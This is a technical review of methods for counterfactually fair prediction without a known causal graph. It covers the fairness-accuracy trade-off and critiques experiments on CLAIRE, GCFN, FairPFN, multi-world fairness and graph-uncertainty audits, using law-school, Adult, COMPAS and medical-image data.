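According to *How to be fair?* (2024), the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. Testing this claim requires two sets of outcomes for the same people. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used a dataset of 856 school students that included both people's guesses about how well each student would do and the students' actual results. It trained predictors on the guesses and tested them on both. Fairer predictors matched the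 guesses less accurately but predicted the actual results more accurately. This is only indirect evidence about counterfactual fairness, because the dataset is small and the methods pursued group criteria such as demographic parity.

Anthis and Veitch study counterfactual fairness, still assuming that S and the true outcome do not influence each other. They prove that if people entered the data because of their features, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors on the unbiased population. The same holds if people entered because of their outcomes, provided the overall outcome rate is the same in the data and the population. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' formula, in which the minimum loss of accuracy is zero when S does not influence the outcome.

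Anthis and Veitch trained predictors on three biased versions of the Adult data with a simulated S and measured their accuracy on both biased and unbiased records. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Source of bias | Unrestricted, biased records | Fair, biased records | Unrestricted, unbiased records | Fair, unbiased records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording outcomes | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 |
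| Selection by outcome | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Selection by features | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

When outcomes were recorded with errors, an auditor who had only the biased records would have estimated that fairness lowered accuracy by nearly six percentage points, when it actually raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The theorem does not cover this case. A predictor trained on the correct outcomes reached 86.7 per cent accuracy, so fairness recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the errors.

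Dutta and colleagues (2019) show more generally, in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, that there are always ideal distributions of the data for which the best classifier is also fair. This does not mean that data from a world without discrimination would follow one of those distributions. Silva's objection to choosing a causal model to suit the predictor applies here too.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) also found a trade-off in practice, with fairness and accuracy almost always in tension from a causal viewpoint across a range of real datasets. Its method divides the added loss among the causal paths from S to the outcome, so a modeller could see how much comes from, say, a path through education. However, the method requires causal knowledge that a modeller without a graph does not have.

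Whether the lost accuracy matters also depends on the outcome being predicted. An employer that predicts past salaries loses nothing of value when its predictions differ from discriminatory salaries. But a lender that underestimates the risk of default loses money, even if the borrower could not repay because of discrimination.

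## What have the experiments shown?

In the published experiments, methods that learn without a causal graph scored much better on fairness than ordinary predictors and usually lost a few points of accuracy. The fairness scores are harder to interpret than the accuracy scores, because they depend on counterfactuals that the researchers had to supply themselves, whereas accuracy is measured against recorded or simulated outcomes.

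### How the studies score fairness

In experiments on real data, researchers usually fit a causal model to the data and treat it as the truth. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues fitted their Level 2 model, in which knowledge, race and sex affect law students' grades and exam scores, and stated that their experiment assumed such a model was true. They drew records from the fitted model with each student's race and sex unchanged, drew them again with either race or sex changed, and compared the predictions for the two sets.

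The fairness score therefore depends on the assumed causal model. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) uses law-school records from the same survey but adds arrows to the causal graph from college grades to the entrance exam score, and from that score to first-year grades, so a predictor can be fair under one model and unfair under the other.

Some evaluations compare predictions across a whole group rather than person by person. Kusner and colleagues plotted the distribution of predictions for all students before and after the counterfactual change. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* describes a similar comparison for CLAIRE, using MMD and the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of predictions must move to match the other.

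Pooling predictions across people weakens a test of counterfactual fairness because, if the sensitive attribute S is exogenous in the scoring model and the model fits the data, the pooled comparison measures only demographic parity and the counterfactuals add nothing. Ma and colleagues, who developed GCFN, and Robertson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each person's factual and counterfactual predictions.

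### Law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues trained their predictors on 80 per cent of the students and tested them on the rest. The root-mean-square error was 0.873 for the predictor that used all features, including race and sex, and 0.894 for the unaware predictor. It was 0.918 for the fair predictor based on residuals and 0.929 for the one based on inferred knowledge.

In their plots, changing a student's race shifted the full predictor's predictions, and shifted the unaware predictor's predictions less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex hardly affects college grades or exam scores in the fitted model. They did not plot their two fair predictors. The one based on knowledge would show no shift by construction, but the one based on residuals comes from a different causal model and might show one.

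The experiment with CLAIRE used records of 20,412 white, Black and Asian students, with race as the only sensitive attribute. Training used 60 per cent of the records and testing used 20 per cent, and the results are averages over ten runs. The fairness scores come from the Level 2 model. Two competing methods had access to that model. One predicts from inferred background factors, and the other, CFP-O, adds a consistency penalty.

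| Predictor | RMSE | MMD | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |
| All features | 0.896 | 259.7 | 65.7 |
| Unaware | 0.909 | 39.1 | 10.1 |
| Inferred background factors | 0.932 | 4.307 | 0.019 |
| CFP-O | 0.929 | 4.325 | 0.020 |
| CLAIRE-M | 0.909 | 4.297 | 0.019 |
| CLAIRE-A | 0.910 | 4.289 | 0.018 |

The Wasserstein distances cannot be in grade units, because the grades have a standard deviation of only about 0.95. The CLAIRE paper probably reports the distances multiplied by 100, since dividing by 100 gives 0.66 for the full predictor, close to the total effect of 0.72 that Guldogan and colleagues found for race.

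CLAIRE had a much lower MMD than the unaware predictor, about 4.3 against 39.1. It scored only slightly better than the model-based methods, with CLAIRE-A's MMD 0.4 per cent lower than that of the predictor based on inferred factors. That predictor should be exactly fair under the scoring model, so its MMD of 4.307 presumably reflects random error in inferring the factors. CLAIRE matched a fair predictor on this measure, but the table gives no evidence that it was fairer.

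The accuracy comparison has a different weakness, because CLAIRE uses neural networks while the full predictor, the unaware predictor and the one based on inferred factors are all linear. Some of CLAIRE's advantage could therefore come from its more flexible predictor rather than from how it handles fairness. Flexibility may not explain the whole gap, since CFP-O is also a neural network and was less accurate than CLAIRE.

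CLAIRE's accuracy is also surprisingly good for a fair predictor. Giving racial groups with different average grades the same average prediction reduces accuracy, and in Guldogan and colleagues' results it raised mean squared error by about 0.07. In the CLAIRE paper's table, the two model-based predictors had errors 0.07 and 0.06 higher than the full predictor's, but CLAIRE-M's error was only 0.024 higher.

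A neural network might make up the difference by finding patterns that the linear full predictor missed. It would have to reduce the mean squared error by about 0.04, and the full predictor reduces it by only 0.10 compared with a constant. Another explanation is that the scoring model fits the real records poorly. The errors were measured on real students and the fairness scores on simulated ones, so CLAIRE's predictions for real students could still depend on race without the scores showing it.

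### Income in the Adult data

CLAIRE's designers also used race and five other features to predict whether each of 31,979 people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They took the scoring model from an earlier study.

| Predictor | Accuracy | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 74.5% | 0 |
| All features | 81.5% | 50.5 |
| Unaware | 80.9% | 16.8 |
| Inferred background factors | 74.5% | 3.582 |
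| CFP-O | 74.8% | 3.623 |
| CLAIRE-M | 77.8% | 3.552 |
| CLAIRE-A | 78.0% | 3.547 |

CLAIRE-A kept half of the full predictor's seven-point lead in accuracy over the constant predictor, while the model-based methods kept almost none of it. Accuracy is a crude measure here because about three quarters of the people earn less than the threshold. A predictor that never gives anyone more than a 50 per cent chance of a high income is only as accurate as the constant predictor, even if it ranks people well. The model-based predictors may therefore be more informative than they appear in the table.

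Robertson and colleagues tested a pre-trained version of CLAIRE on the Adult dataset and saw little improvement over exponentiated gradient reduction, an algorithm that trains a predictor under a group-fairness constraint. If this result applies to individual counterfactuals, it is a poor one, because the group-fairness algorithm did about as badly as random guessing when they compared each person's prediction with the prediction for that person's counterfactual.

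This retest is only a weak reason to doubt CLAIRE's published results. Robertson and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, mention it in a single footnote, without numbers or the measure they used. They also scored fairness with a causal model they had fitted themselves, and a pretrained network may not suit records that someone else has prepared differently. An independent team that retrained CLAIRE from scratch and reported the same measures would provide much better evidence.

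Ma and colleagues tested GCFN on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They did not rank it against other methods on these data because the true counterfactuals are unknown. They plotted the distributions of predictions for men and women, which is a check of demographic parity. The two distributions overlapped more as the weight on the consistency penalty rose from 0.5 to 1,000. GCFN's predictor does not take gender as an input, so at very large weights the overlap could also mean that the predictions were collapsing towards a constant.

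Another experiment measured how accuracy and counterfactual fairness changed as the weight on the fairness penalty rose from 0 to 1, using counterfactuals generated by GCFN. Unfairness fell, as expected, because training penalises the same kind of difference that the test measures. The test would not detect people paired with the wrong counterfactuals, because the same generator supplied the counterfactuals for training.

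The Adult dataset is a questionable test. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have criticised its sampling bias and arbitrary income threshold, but say they kept it because its causal model is widely accepted and similar studies use it. Fawkes and colleagues also found a selection problem in the data, which is another reason to doubt it as a test of fairness by gender.

### Simulations with a wrong graph

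CLAIRE's designers argue that using no causal graph is safer than relying on a wrong one. They tested this on their synthetic data, with four groups containing 50, 40, 5 and 5 per cent of the people. In the first test, the model-based methods used a graph that reversed the arrow from the outcome Y to the feature X₂.

| Method | RMSE | MMD | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred factors, true graph | 1.34 | 8.42 | 3.07 |
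| Inferred factors, reversed arrow | 1.30 | 10.11 | 3.79 |
| CFP-O, true graph | 1.32 | 8.48 | 3.32 |
| CFP-O, reversed arrow | 1.29 | 10.94 | 3.84 |
| CLAIRE-M | 1.32 | 7.52 | 2.63 |
| CLAIRE-A | 1.31 | 7.49 | 2.58 |

The reversed arrow raised the MMD by 20 per cent for one model-based method and 29 per cent for the other. It also made both slightly more accurate, because they could use X₂, which carries information about S. This is the failure we would expect from the salary example, and a modeller who judged only by accuracy would think the wrong graph was better.

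The second test removed the arrow from S to X₁. In these data, S has little effect on X₁ in the two large groups and a strong effect in the two small ones. For the predictor based on inferred factors, removing the arrow raised the MMD between predictions for the two large groups from 6.05 to 6.63, and between the two small groups from 8.41 to 10.32, so the error affected the small groups more. CLAIRE-A scored 6.05 and 7.90 on the same comparisons.

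These results show that a wrong graph does harm, but they are weaker evidence on whether CLAIRE is fair. A predictor based on inferred factors and the true graph should have an MMD close to zero, but it scored 8.42, with a standard deviation of 0.70 across runs. CLAIRE-M scored only a little lower, at 7.52. The comparison also leaves out the full and unaware predictors, so we can't tell whether 7.52 is closer to the score of a fair predictor or to that of ordinary training.

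The simulation's printed equations do not fit the reported errors either. They give the four groups average outcomes of 0, 0.2, 2 and 6. Any predictor that gave all four groups the same average prediction would have an RMSE of at least 1.48, but the six predictors in the table have RMSEs between 1.29 and 1.34. Either the equations contain a misprint or none of the six was counterfactually fair, including the two that used the true graph. A misprint seems more likely. If the group effects were 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2, the minimum would be 0.78, which is below the reported errors.

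S is exogenous in this simulation, as CLAIRE assumes, and the CLAIRE experiments include no case where that assumption fails. The simulation therefore compares a graph-based method whose assumptions are wrong with a graph-free method whose assumption about S is right.

### Simulations with known counterfactuals

Ma and colleagues simulated data so that they could compute each person's true counterfactual. One dataset has 10,000 records generated entirely from equations. Two others have 101,570 records each and take sex, race and residence from the law-school data. In these two, equations use those features and a little noise to produce a college grade and an exam score, and then a yes-or-no outcome. The equations use S-shaped curves in one dataset and sine waves, which are harder to learn, in the other.

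They compared GCFN with seven other methods, over five runs each, on their utility score, which is accuracy minus γ times the mean squared difference in predictions. GCFN had the highest utility, by up to about 30 per cent on the law-school simulations, and its lead tended to grow with γ. If two methods are both 70 per cent accurate, the better one is perfectly fair, and γ is 1, a 30 per cent lead means that the other method changes a person's predicted probability by about 0.4 when their sex changes.

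The tuning favours GCFN. Ma and colleagues chose GCFN's fairness weight to do well on the utility score and did the same for HSCIC, but for most of the other methods they followed the tuning procedures in the original papers, which had other goals. They cite CLAIRE but did not include it among the seven methods, so the experiment does not compare it with GCFN.

The generator learned most of the effect of S instead of copying the original features. The mean squared distance between each person's true and generated counterfactual features, scaled so that copying the original features would give 1, was 0.14 on the fully synthetic data, and 0.05 and 0.08 on the two law-school simulations.

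However, this was an easy test. The law-school simulations add as little noise to the features as the fully synthetic data do, so among people of the same race and residence, the features depend mostly on sex. A generator could do well by learning the average difference between men and women in each race and residence group, without learning which individual man corresponds to which woman.

A harder simulation would include features with large individual differences, and some of these features would depend on U in opposite directions in the two groups. It would also include several features that the generator could pair in rotated ways, and give every method the same predictor network and the same amount of tuning. GCFN and CLAIRE could both fail on such data, and the simulation would measure how large their errors are.

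Kher and colleagues tested the neural causal model approach on two datasets. One is simulated and contains 5,000 insurance records with five background factors, four features and a continuous sensitive attribute. The other is their real crime dataset, with 1,794 training records and only 200 test records. They repeated fairness training three to five times at each weight.

When they compared the areas under the trade-off lines, their MMD-based fairness loss did better than an earlier squared loss by Vincent Grari and colleagues. They used their own generator with both losses, so the result supports the new loss but does not show whether the generator is better than others. They also propose the new loss as the measure of fairness on test data, which gives an advantage to predictors trained to minimise it. The result appears in one chart, without a table of numbers or a comparison with CLAIRE.

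### Predicting reoffending

Among these studies, Ma and colleagues' test on COMPAS comes closest to a real decision. Courts have used the COMPAS score to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The dataset covers more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records who reoffended within two years. Race is the sensitive attribute, and it may influence the features that describe prior convictions and the current charge.

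| | COMPAS score | GCFN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| Rated high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 26.9% | 30.3% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate, which fell from 41.98 to 35.19 per cent for Black defendants. The four rates imply that about 56 per cent of these defendants reoffended. Among 1,000 of them, GCFN would wrongly rate about 30 fewer as high risk but miss about 19 more who went on to reoffend.

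Part of this change comes from a stricter standard for calling someone high risk. The share of defendants rated high risk fell from 59 to 54 per cent, and raising the cut-off on the COMPAS score would also lower false positives and raise false negatives. GCFN did slightly more than that, since its accuracy also rose by about one percentage point. But Ma and colleagues trained GCFN to predict reoffending from this county's records, so it might have outperformed the COMPAS score even without a fairness penalty.

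There is no comparison with the same network trained without the penalty, which would show what the penalty contributed. The table also has no figures for white defendants, so it cannot show whether the gap between the groups narrowed. The false positive rate does not measure counterfactual fairness, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which may themselves depend on race.

Ma and colleagues also describe two defendants, one Black with two prior charges and one white with seven. The COMPAS score tracked their race, while GCFN's prediction tracked their prior charges. GCFN's prediction seems fairer, but the example does not show whether it discounts the part of a person's record that comes from race. A counterfactually fair predictor should do this, since race may influence prior convictions under GCFN's own assumptions.

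### Augmentation with and without a causal graph

None of these experiments isolates the value of the graph by giving otherwise identical generators more or less causal knowledge. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, did this for medical images. Their generators differ in what happens to a patient's other characteristics when the researchers change one of them:

- In the deterministic version, the others stay the same.
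- In the undirected version, anything statistically associated with the changed characteristic changes too.
- In the causal version, only its effects change, following the arrows of a graph.

One experiment used 187,000 chest X-rays and a causal graph in which age affects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and both affect lung volume. The researchers biased the training data so that sex predicted the disease. At the 95 per cent level, for example, 95 per cent of the men were healthy and 95 per cent of the women had the disease. They generated a synthetic image for each real one, reversing these proportions so that the combined data were balanced, and trained a classifier on both. They tested it on unbiased images.

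The table shows the results for synthetic images made by altering real ones. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The first column averages over several levels of bias and shares of labelled images. The gap columns show the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups on a separate database.

| Synthetic images | AUC | Gap between age groups | Gap between sexes |
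|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.789 | 0.087 | 0.021 |
| Deterministic | 0.798 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Undirected | 0.815 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| Causal | 0.817 | 0.067 | 0.019 |

Synthetic images improved accuracy on average, and knowing which characteristics were related helped more than knowing which caused which. The gap between the sexes, which the rebalancing was meant to reduce, barely changed. The gains were largest when few images had labels. When sex predicted the disease perfectly, the classifier had an AUC of 0.503, about the same as guessing, and altering images with the causal generator raised it only to 0.527.

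The undirected generator was the least effective at closing the age gap. When the researchers changed a patient's disease status, the generator also changed the patient's apparent age, because the disease is more common in older patients. The synthetic data therefore strengthened the link between age and disease. The deterministic generator did not have this problem, and it narrowed the age gap slightly more than the causal generator did.

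Ibrahim and colleagues also used coloured images of handwritten digits, for which they chose the causal process. With the correct graph, the causal generator was the best or close to it for every intervention. When they reversed the graph's arrows, it did about as badly as the worse of the other two generators for each intervention.

The digit tests also show when the direction of the arrows matters. The undirected generator did nearly as well as the causal one when the researchers changed a characteristic with no causes, but it failed when they changed an effect, because it altered the causes too. An exogenous sensitive attribute S has no causes in the model, so a generator that learns only associations can reproduce the right distribution of records for each group. This supports CLAIRE's decision to omit arrows if S is exogenous, but it does not help with pairing individuals across groups.

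## What else can be done when the causal graph is unknown?

Each augmentation method uses one way of pairing people across groups. FairPFN instead averages over a huge number of simulated causal models, and multi-world fairness requires a predictor to be nearly fair under every model on a list. Methods for partly known graphs use only what the modeller can establish from the data and their own knowledge. An auditor can also measure how much the assessment of a predictor's fairness varies between plausible graphs.

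### A network trained on simulated causal models

FairPFN, from Robertson and colleagues, builds on TabPFN, a neural network that predicts outcomes from data in tables. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and its developers trained it on simulated datasets. A modeller gives it labelled records together with the records to predict, and it returns all the predictions in one pass, with no further training.

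FairPFN's training repeated these steps for about 1.5 million simulated causal models, which took about three days on one graphics card:

1. Draw a random causal model. The software represents it as a small neural network with some connections removed, where each unit is a variable computed from its causes and some noise.
2. Make one of the inputs S, with two possible values. Pick features from the middle layers and a yes-or-no outcome from the last layer.
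3. Generate a dataset from this model.
4. Cut the arrows that leave S and regenerate everyone's outcome with the same background factors and noise.
5. Give the transformer part of the original dataset as examples, including the biased outcomes. Have it predict outcomes for the remaining people from their original records, and score it against the regenerated outcomes.

Suppose X = S + U, and people have a good outcome when X plus some noise exceeds a threshold. If the arrow from S is cut, the outcome is good when U plus the noise exceeds the threshold. To predict this outcome well, the network has to estimate from the examples how much S adds to X, and subtract it.

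Robertson and colleagues describe the trained network as approximating an average over causal models:

$$p(y_f \mid x, D) \propto \int p(y_f \mid x, \varphi)\, p(D \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi)\, d\varphi.$$

Here D is the dataset the modeller supplies, y_f is the outcome without S's influence, φ is a causal model and p(φ) is how often the simulator draws φ. A model gets more weight if it fits the data better and the simulator draws it more often.

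This average does not remove the identification problem. The shift and mirror models fit the same data equally well, so their relative weight depends entirely on the simulator. In the simulator, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, passed through a function that never decreases. Within one layer, U therefore pushes a variable in the same direction whatever the value of S, and reversing that direction takes several layers. The simulator probably draws shift-like models far more often than mirror-like ones. If so, FairPFN relies on much the same assumption as matching by rank, but the assumption is in the simulator's settings, where users are unlikely to look for it.

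The loss also doesn't compare the prediction for a person with the prediction for their counterfactual. If a record doesn't determine U, as in the pass/fail example, the best prediction of the regenerated outcome can still change with S.

### How FairPFN performed

Robertson and colleagues generated 600 test datasets, 100 for each of six causal structures, with between 100 and 10,000 records each. They measured accuracy and fairness. Their fairness measure was the average treatment effect, which is the average prediction with everyone's S set to one value minus the average with it set to the other. In 40 per cent of the datasets FairPFN was on the Pareto front, meaning that no competitor did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. This is a good result, because some of the competitors had the true counterfactuals or background factors. However, all six structures fit the assumptions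 built into the simulator.

FairPFN left effects of up to about 0.2 in either direction, and the largest occurred mainly on datasets with fewer than 250 records. FairPFN tended to overcorrect when S had a strong effect on the outcome.

On the law-school and Adult data, with race as S, the average treatment effect was below 0.01, measured with causal models the team had fitted. Adult had little effect to remove, since Robertson and colleagues put the ordinary predictor's effect on it at only 0.03 in a 2024 workshop version of the study. On Adult, a predictor built from the fitted causal model was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN.

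An average treatment effect near zero can also hide large individual effects that cancel out. The 2025 paper compares each person's prediction with the prediction for their counterfactual, but it gives conflicting figures for the largest difference on the Adult dataset. The figure is below 0.2 in the main text but 0.75 in the caption of an appendix chart, which also gives an average difference of 0.01. If the caption is right, someone's predicted chance of a high income depended mostly on race.

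On the two real datasets, FairPFN's predictions differed by only 0.02 on average from those of Zhou and colleagues' plug-in method with equal weights, which averages over a person's actual and counterfactual records. FairPFN came this close without seeing any counterfactuals.

FairPFN handles only binary outcomes and a single binary sensitive attribute, which it assumes is exogenous. In simulations where other variables caused the sensitive attribute, or where there were several sensitive attributes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier. Because it returns only predictions, nothing would alert a user to this failure. On the law-school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions correlated with sex more strongly than the ordinary predictor's did.

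Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the released FairPFN on 120 tasks from US census surveys, one for each combination of five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states. FairPFN narrowed some of the gaps between groups but reduced accuracy, and their own method, FairTFM, did better on both. The comparison is limited because FairTFM is designed to satisfy group criteria such as demographic parity, whereas FairPFN targets counterfactual fairness, and the two networks also differ in size and training data. A counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity when S is exogenous, so the remaining gaps mean that either FairPFN left some of S's influence in place or S was not exogenous in these data. Kenfack and colleagues also point out that FairPFN has no setting for trading fairness against accuracy.

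Training on simulated causal models does not by itself make a predictor fair. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested TabPFN, whose training has no step that cuts S's arrows. It was usually more accurate than standard methods, but its gains in fairness were moderate and inconsistent. In one test, they removed 70 per cent of certain subgroups, such as women who worked long hours, from the Adult training data. TabPFN's gap between groups in positive predictions was 0.23 after training on this biased data and 0.16 after training on an unbiased sample of the same size. Logistic regression had similar gaps of 0.21 and 0.13.

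### Being nearly fair under several causal models

A predictor that averages over causal models can be quite unfair under any one of them. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) rejects averaging partly for this reason and partly because a regulator may want a limit on unfairness that holds under every plausible model. In its method, multi-world fairness, the modeller supplies a list of causal models and trains a predictor to be nearly fair under each.

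Exact fairness under every model would usually be too much to ask. Suppose S adds 1 point to a score X, and half of that comes through hours of study. One expert wants the counterfactual to change the whole point. Another thinks that hours of study are a person's own responsibility, so the counterfactual should change only half a point. A predictor that satisfies both needs

$$f(x, 0) = f(x + 1, 1) = f(x + 0.5, 1) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

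Predictions for people with S = 1 would then have to repeat every half point of X, so a predictor that only rises or only falls with X would have to be constant. The predictor X − 0.75S changes by 0.25 under either expert's model, so both experts can accept it if they can tolerate a change of that size. If they can tolerate only 0.1, they can scale it down to 0.4(X − 0.75S).

Russell and colleagues call a predictor (ε, δ)-approximately fair if, for any record, changing S changes the prediction by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Training adds a penalty for each model j on the list:

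$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_j \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; |f(X, S) - f(X'_j, S')| - \varepsilon\big\}\Big].$$

The penalty ignores differences smaller than ε. The modeller raises λ until the condition holds.

They tested the method on the law-school data with two models from the original proposal, one based on knowledge and one on residuals. They also tested it on COMPAS with two models that disagree about some arrows. Each time, they chose the smallest λ that met the condition for 95 per cent of people under both models. On the law-school data, the error rose as the tolerance shrank. On COMPAS, the predictors clearly beat a constant prediction, and their accuracy came closer to the unconstrained predictor's as the tolerance grew. The results appear only in charts.

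A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked where the list of models would come from, since a modeller who does not know the graph usually has only data. This is a serious objection to the method as a general solution. The method suits a dispute over two or three well-developed accounts, such as the one about hours of study. It does not help a modeller who has no account, and it gives no protection if the true model is missing from the list.

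### Using only what the data can settle

Causal discovery can produce a list of graphs automatically, but the list is often long. Zuo and colleagues look for features that S does not influence in any of the graphs, and sort the rest into definite and possible descendants of S. This avoids comparing counterfactuals across the list.

Their algorithm can sometimes establish that a feature descends from S without identifying the causal path. Suppose causal discovery finds undirected edges from S to education and from S to neighbourhood, no edge between education and neighbourhood, and an arrow from each of them to income. If both undirected edges pointed into S, education and neighbourhood would be associated among people with the same S, and discovery would have detected this and drawn the arrows. So at least one edge must point away from S, which makes income a descendant of S in every graph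 that discovery leaves possible. If the modeller also knows that nothing causes S, both edges point away from it.

Zuo and colleagues' strict predictor uses only definite non-descendants of S, and their relaxed one adds the possible descendants. They tested both on 100 random linear models with ten variables each:

| Predictor | Total effect | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Unaware | 0.20 | 0.64 |
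| Relaxed | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.07 |
| Strict | 0 | 1.14 |

The strict predictor loses accuracy mostly because it gives up descendants of S. Even with the true graph, its error would be 1.07, and uncertainty about the graph adds only 0.07. These tests leave out mistakes in discovery, because Zuo and colleagues derived each list of graphs from the true one.

They ran causal discovery on real records of 395 students, to predict mathematics grades without bias by sex. In the learned graph, sex influenced only four features: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Dropping these features raised the error from 3.49 to 3.51, far less than the variation between test splits. The total effect of sex on the predictions was zero, but the counterfactuals presumably came from the same learned graph, which would guarantee this result. With so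 few records, the algorithm could easily have missed weaker influences of sex on other features.

Unlike with augmentation and FairPFN, the choice between shift, mirror and rotated pairings makes no difference to the strict predictor, because its features are the same in every counterfactual. Its guarantee depends only on the graph, but it must discard every feature that S affects.

A simpler test can suggest which features S affects, but it can miss some. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) consider organisations that hold different features of the same people, such as a bank and an employer. For each feature, their software checks whether a noisy summary of S helps to predict it once the organisation's other features are known. This flags candidates, and a declared policy then decides which features may change in a counterfactual.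 They say that the screening does not identify causes, and the salary example shows why. Race influences the car a person buys, but only through education and salary. Among people with the same education, race does not help to predict the car, so the screening would treat the car as unaffected. Unless the people who wrote the policy noticed, the counterfactual would keep the old car, which is the same error that a reversed arrow caused earlier.

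### Graphs over clusters of variables

Causal discovery becomes unreliable with many variables because it needs so many independence tests. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by grouping variables into clusters, such as all of a person's medical results. One cluster has an arrow to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second.

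The method aims at interventional fairness, which requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid do(S = s), do(A = a)) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid do(S = s'), do(A = a)),$$

where do(·) marks an intervention on the whole population. A stands for admissible features, which the modeller decides a predictor may use even if S influences them. Chikahara's example is a physical test for a physically demanding job.

This criterion is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it compares whole populations without conditioning on anyone's record. The earlier predictor whose output flips for every person when S changes is interventionally fair, because the flips cancel out. If S is exogenous and there are no admissible features, interventional fairness is the same as demographic parity, so the graph isn't needed. The graph matters when something causes S or when the modeller treats some features as admissible.

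Training works as follows:

1. The modeller groups the variables into clusters so that the arrows between clusters form no loops.
2. A discovery algorithm finds a cluster graph, leaving some edges undirected.
3. For each possible set of causes of S, the software lists the clusters that the modeller would need to adjust for.
4. For each list, it estimates how predictions would be distributed if everyone had a given value of S. If birthplace influences religion, for example, it weights each person by the inverse of the probability of their religion given their birthplace. Birthplace then has the same mix in every religious group.
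5. The penalty is the largest gap between groups across all the lists, measured with MMD.

If causal discovery is correct, at least one list is correct, so the largest gap is at least as big as the true one, apart from sampling error. GCFN's maximum over ten generators doesn't guarantee this.

In tests on three real datasets, Chikahara measured unfairness using causal graphs from earlier studies. OULAD contains records of university students.

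| Dataset | All features: AUC | Unfairness | Unaware: AUC | Unfairness | Cluster method: AUC | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 | 0.030 | 0.805 | 0.018 | 0.829 | 0.014 |
| German Credit | 0.762 | 0.173 | 0.695 | 0.101 | 0.760 | 0.065 |
| OULAD | 0.697 | 0.061 | 0.654 | 0.004 | 0.660 | 0.001 |

The cluster method did better than the unaware predictor on both measures every time. On the Adult dataset, however, the difference in unfairness was smaller than the variation between runs. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the features, including the sensitive ones.

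### Auditing a predictor over many graphs

A modeller who already has a predictor may only want to know whether it is fair. Valério and colleagues propose an audit that reports how far the answer depends on the graph:

1. The auditor states any restrictions, for example that race cannot be an effect of prior convictions.
2. The software draws many random samples with replacement from the training records and runs causal discovery on each.
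3. It collects every graph that fits each result and measures how much the graphs disagree. An arrow that appears in half of them gets the maximum disagreement score of 1, and one that appears in 90 per cent gets 0.47.
4. It fits a linear causal model to each graph and computes a counterfactual for each person in the test data.
5. It reports how many predictions switch when S changes, with an average and a 95 per cent interval across the graphs.

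Valério and colleagues applied this to three classifiers trained on COMPAS to predict reoffending without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before the other features, with no arrows among the three, which left 352 graphs. Depending on the classifier, changing white defendants' race to Black switched 27 to 42 per cent of the predictions that they would not reoffend, and changing Black defendants' race to white switched 28 to 39 per cent of the predictions that they would. The intervals were narrow. For one classifier, the interval for the white-to-Black rate ran from 0.288 to 0.288.

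On Adult, with gender as S, the unrestricted audit suggested no discrimination, but with wide uncertainty. When the auditors required sex, age, race and native country to come first in the causal order, the audit found bias against women with high confidence. The graph counts behind this result contain an error, because the paper reports 29 distinct causal discovery results from ten samples, which can give at most ten.

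The intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. Every model in the audit is linear and keeps each person's error terms fixed when S changes, so all of them use the shift pairing. An interval of zero width therefore means that the graphs agree, but different equations could still give a different answer. The audit also assumes no hidden variables, and that selection into the data causes no bias, which is doubtful for Adult.

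Restrictions carry a similar risk. In a simulation, Valério and colleagues required S to come before two features. Changing S from 0 to 1 then switched 58 per cent of logistic regression's negative predictions (interval 50 to 67 per cent). When they forbade an arrow from S to one of the features, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent (interval 0 to 7 per cent). An auditor who wrongly forbade an arrow could therefore report with confidence that an unfair predictor was fair.

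### How these methods compare with augmentation

| Method | What the user must know or assume | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | S is exogenous; for GCFN, also which features S may influence | At best, demographic parity | The generator pairs people wrongly, and no data can show it |
| FairPFN | S is exogenous, with two values | Nothing formal | Reality differs from the simulator, or there are few records |
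| Multi-world fairness | A list of complete causal models | Near-fairness for most people under every listed model | The true model is not on the list |
| Partly known graph, strict predictor | No hidden common causes or selection bias | Counterfactual fairness, whatever the equations | Discovery misses an influence of S, or no useful features remain |
| Cluster graph | Clusters without loops; no hidden common causes | A limit on interventional unfairness | Discovery misses a link, or unfairness to individuals cancels out |
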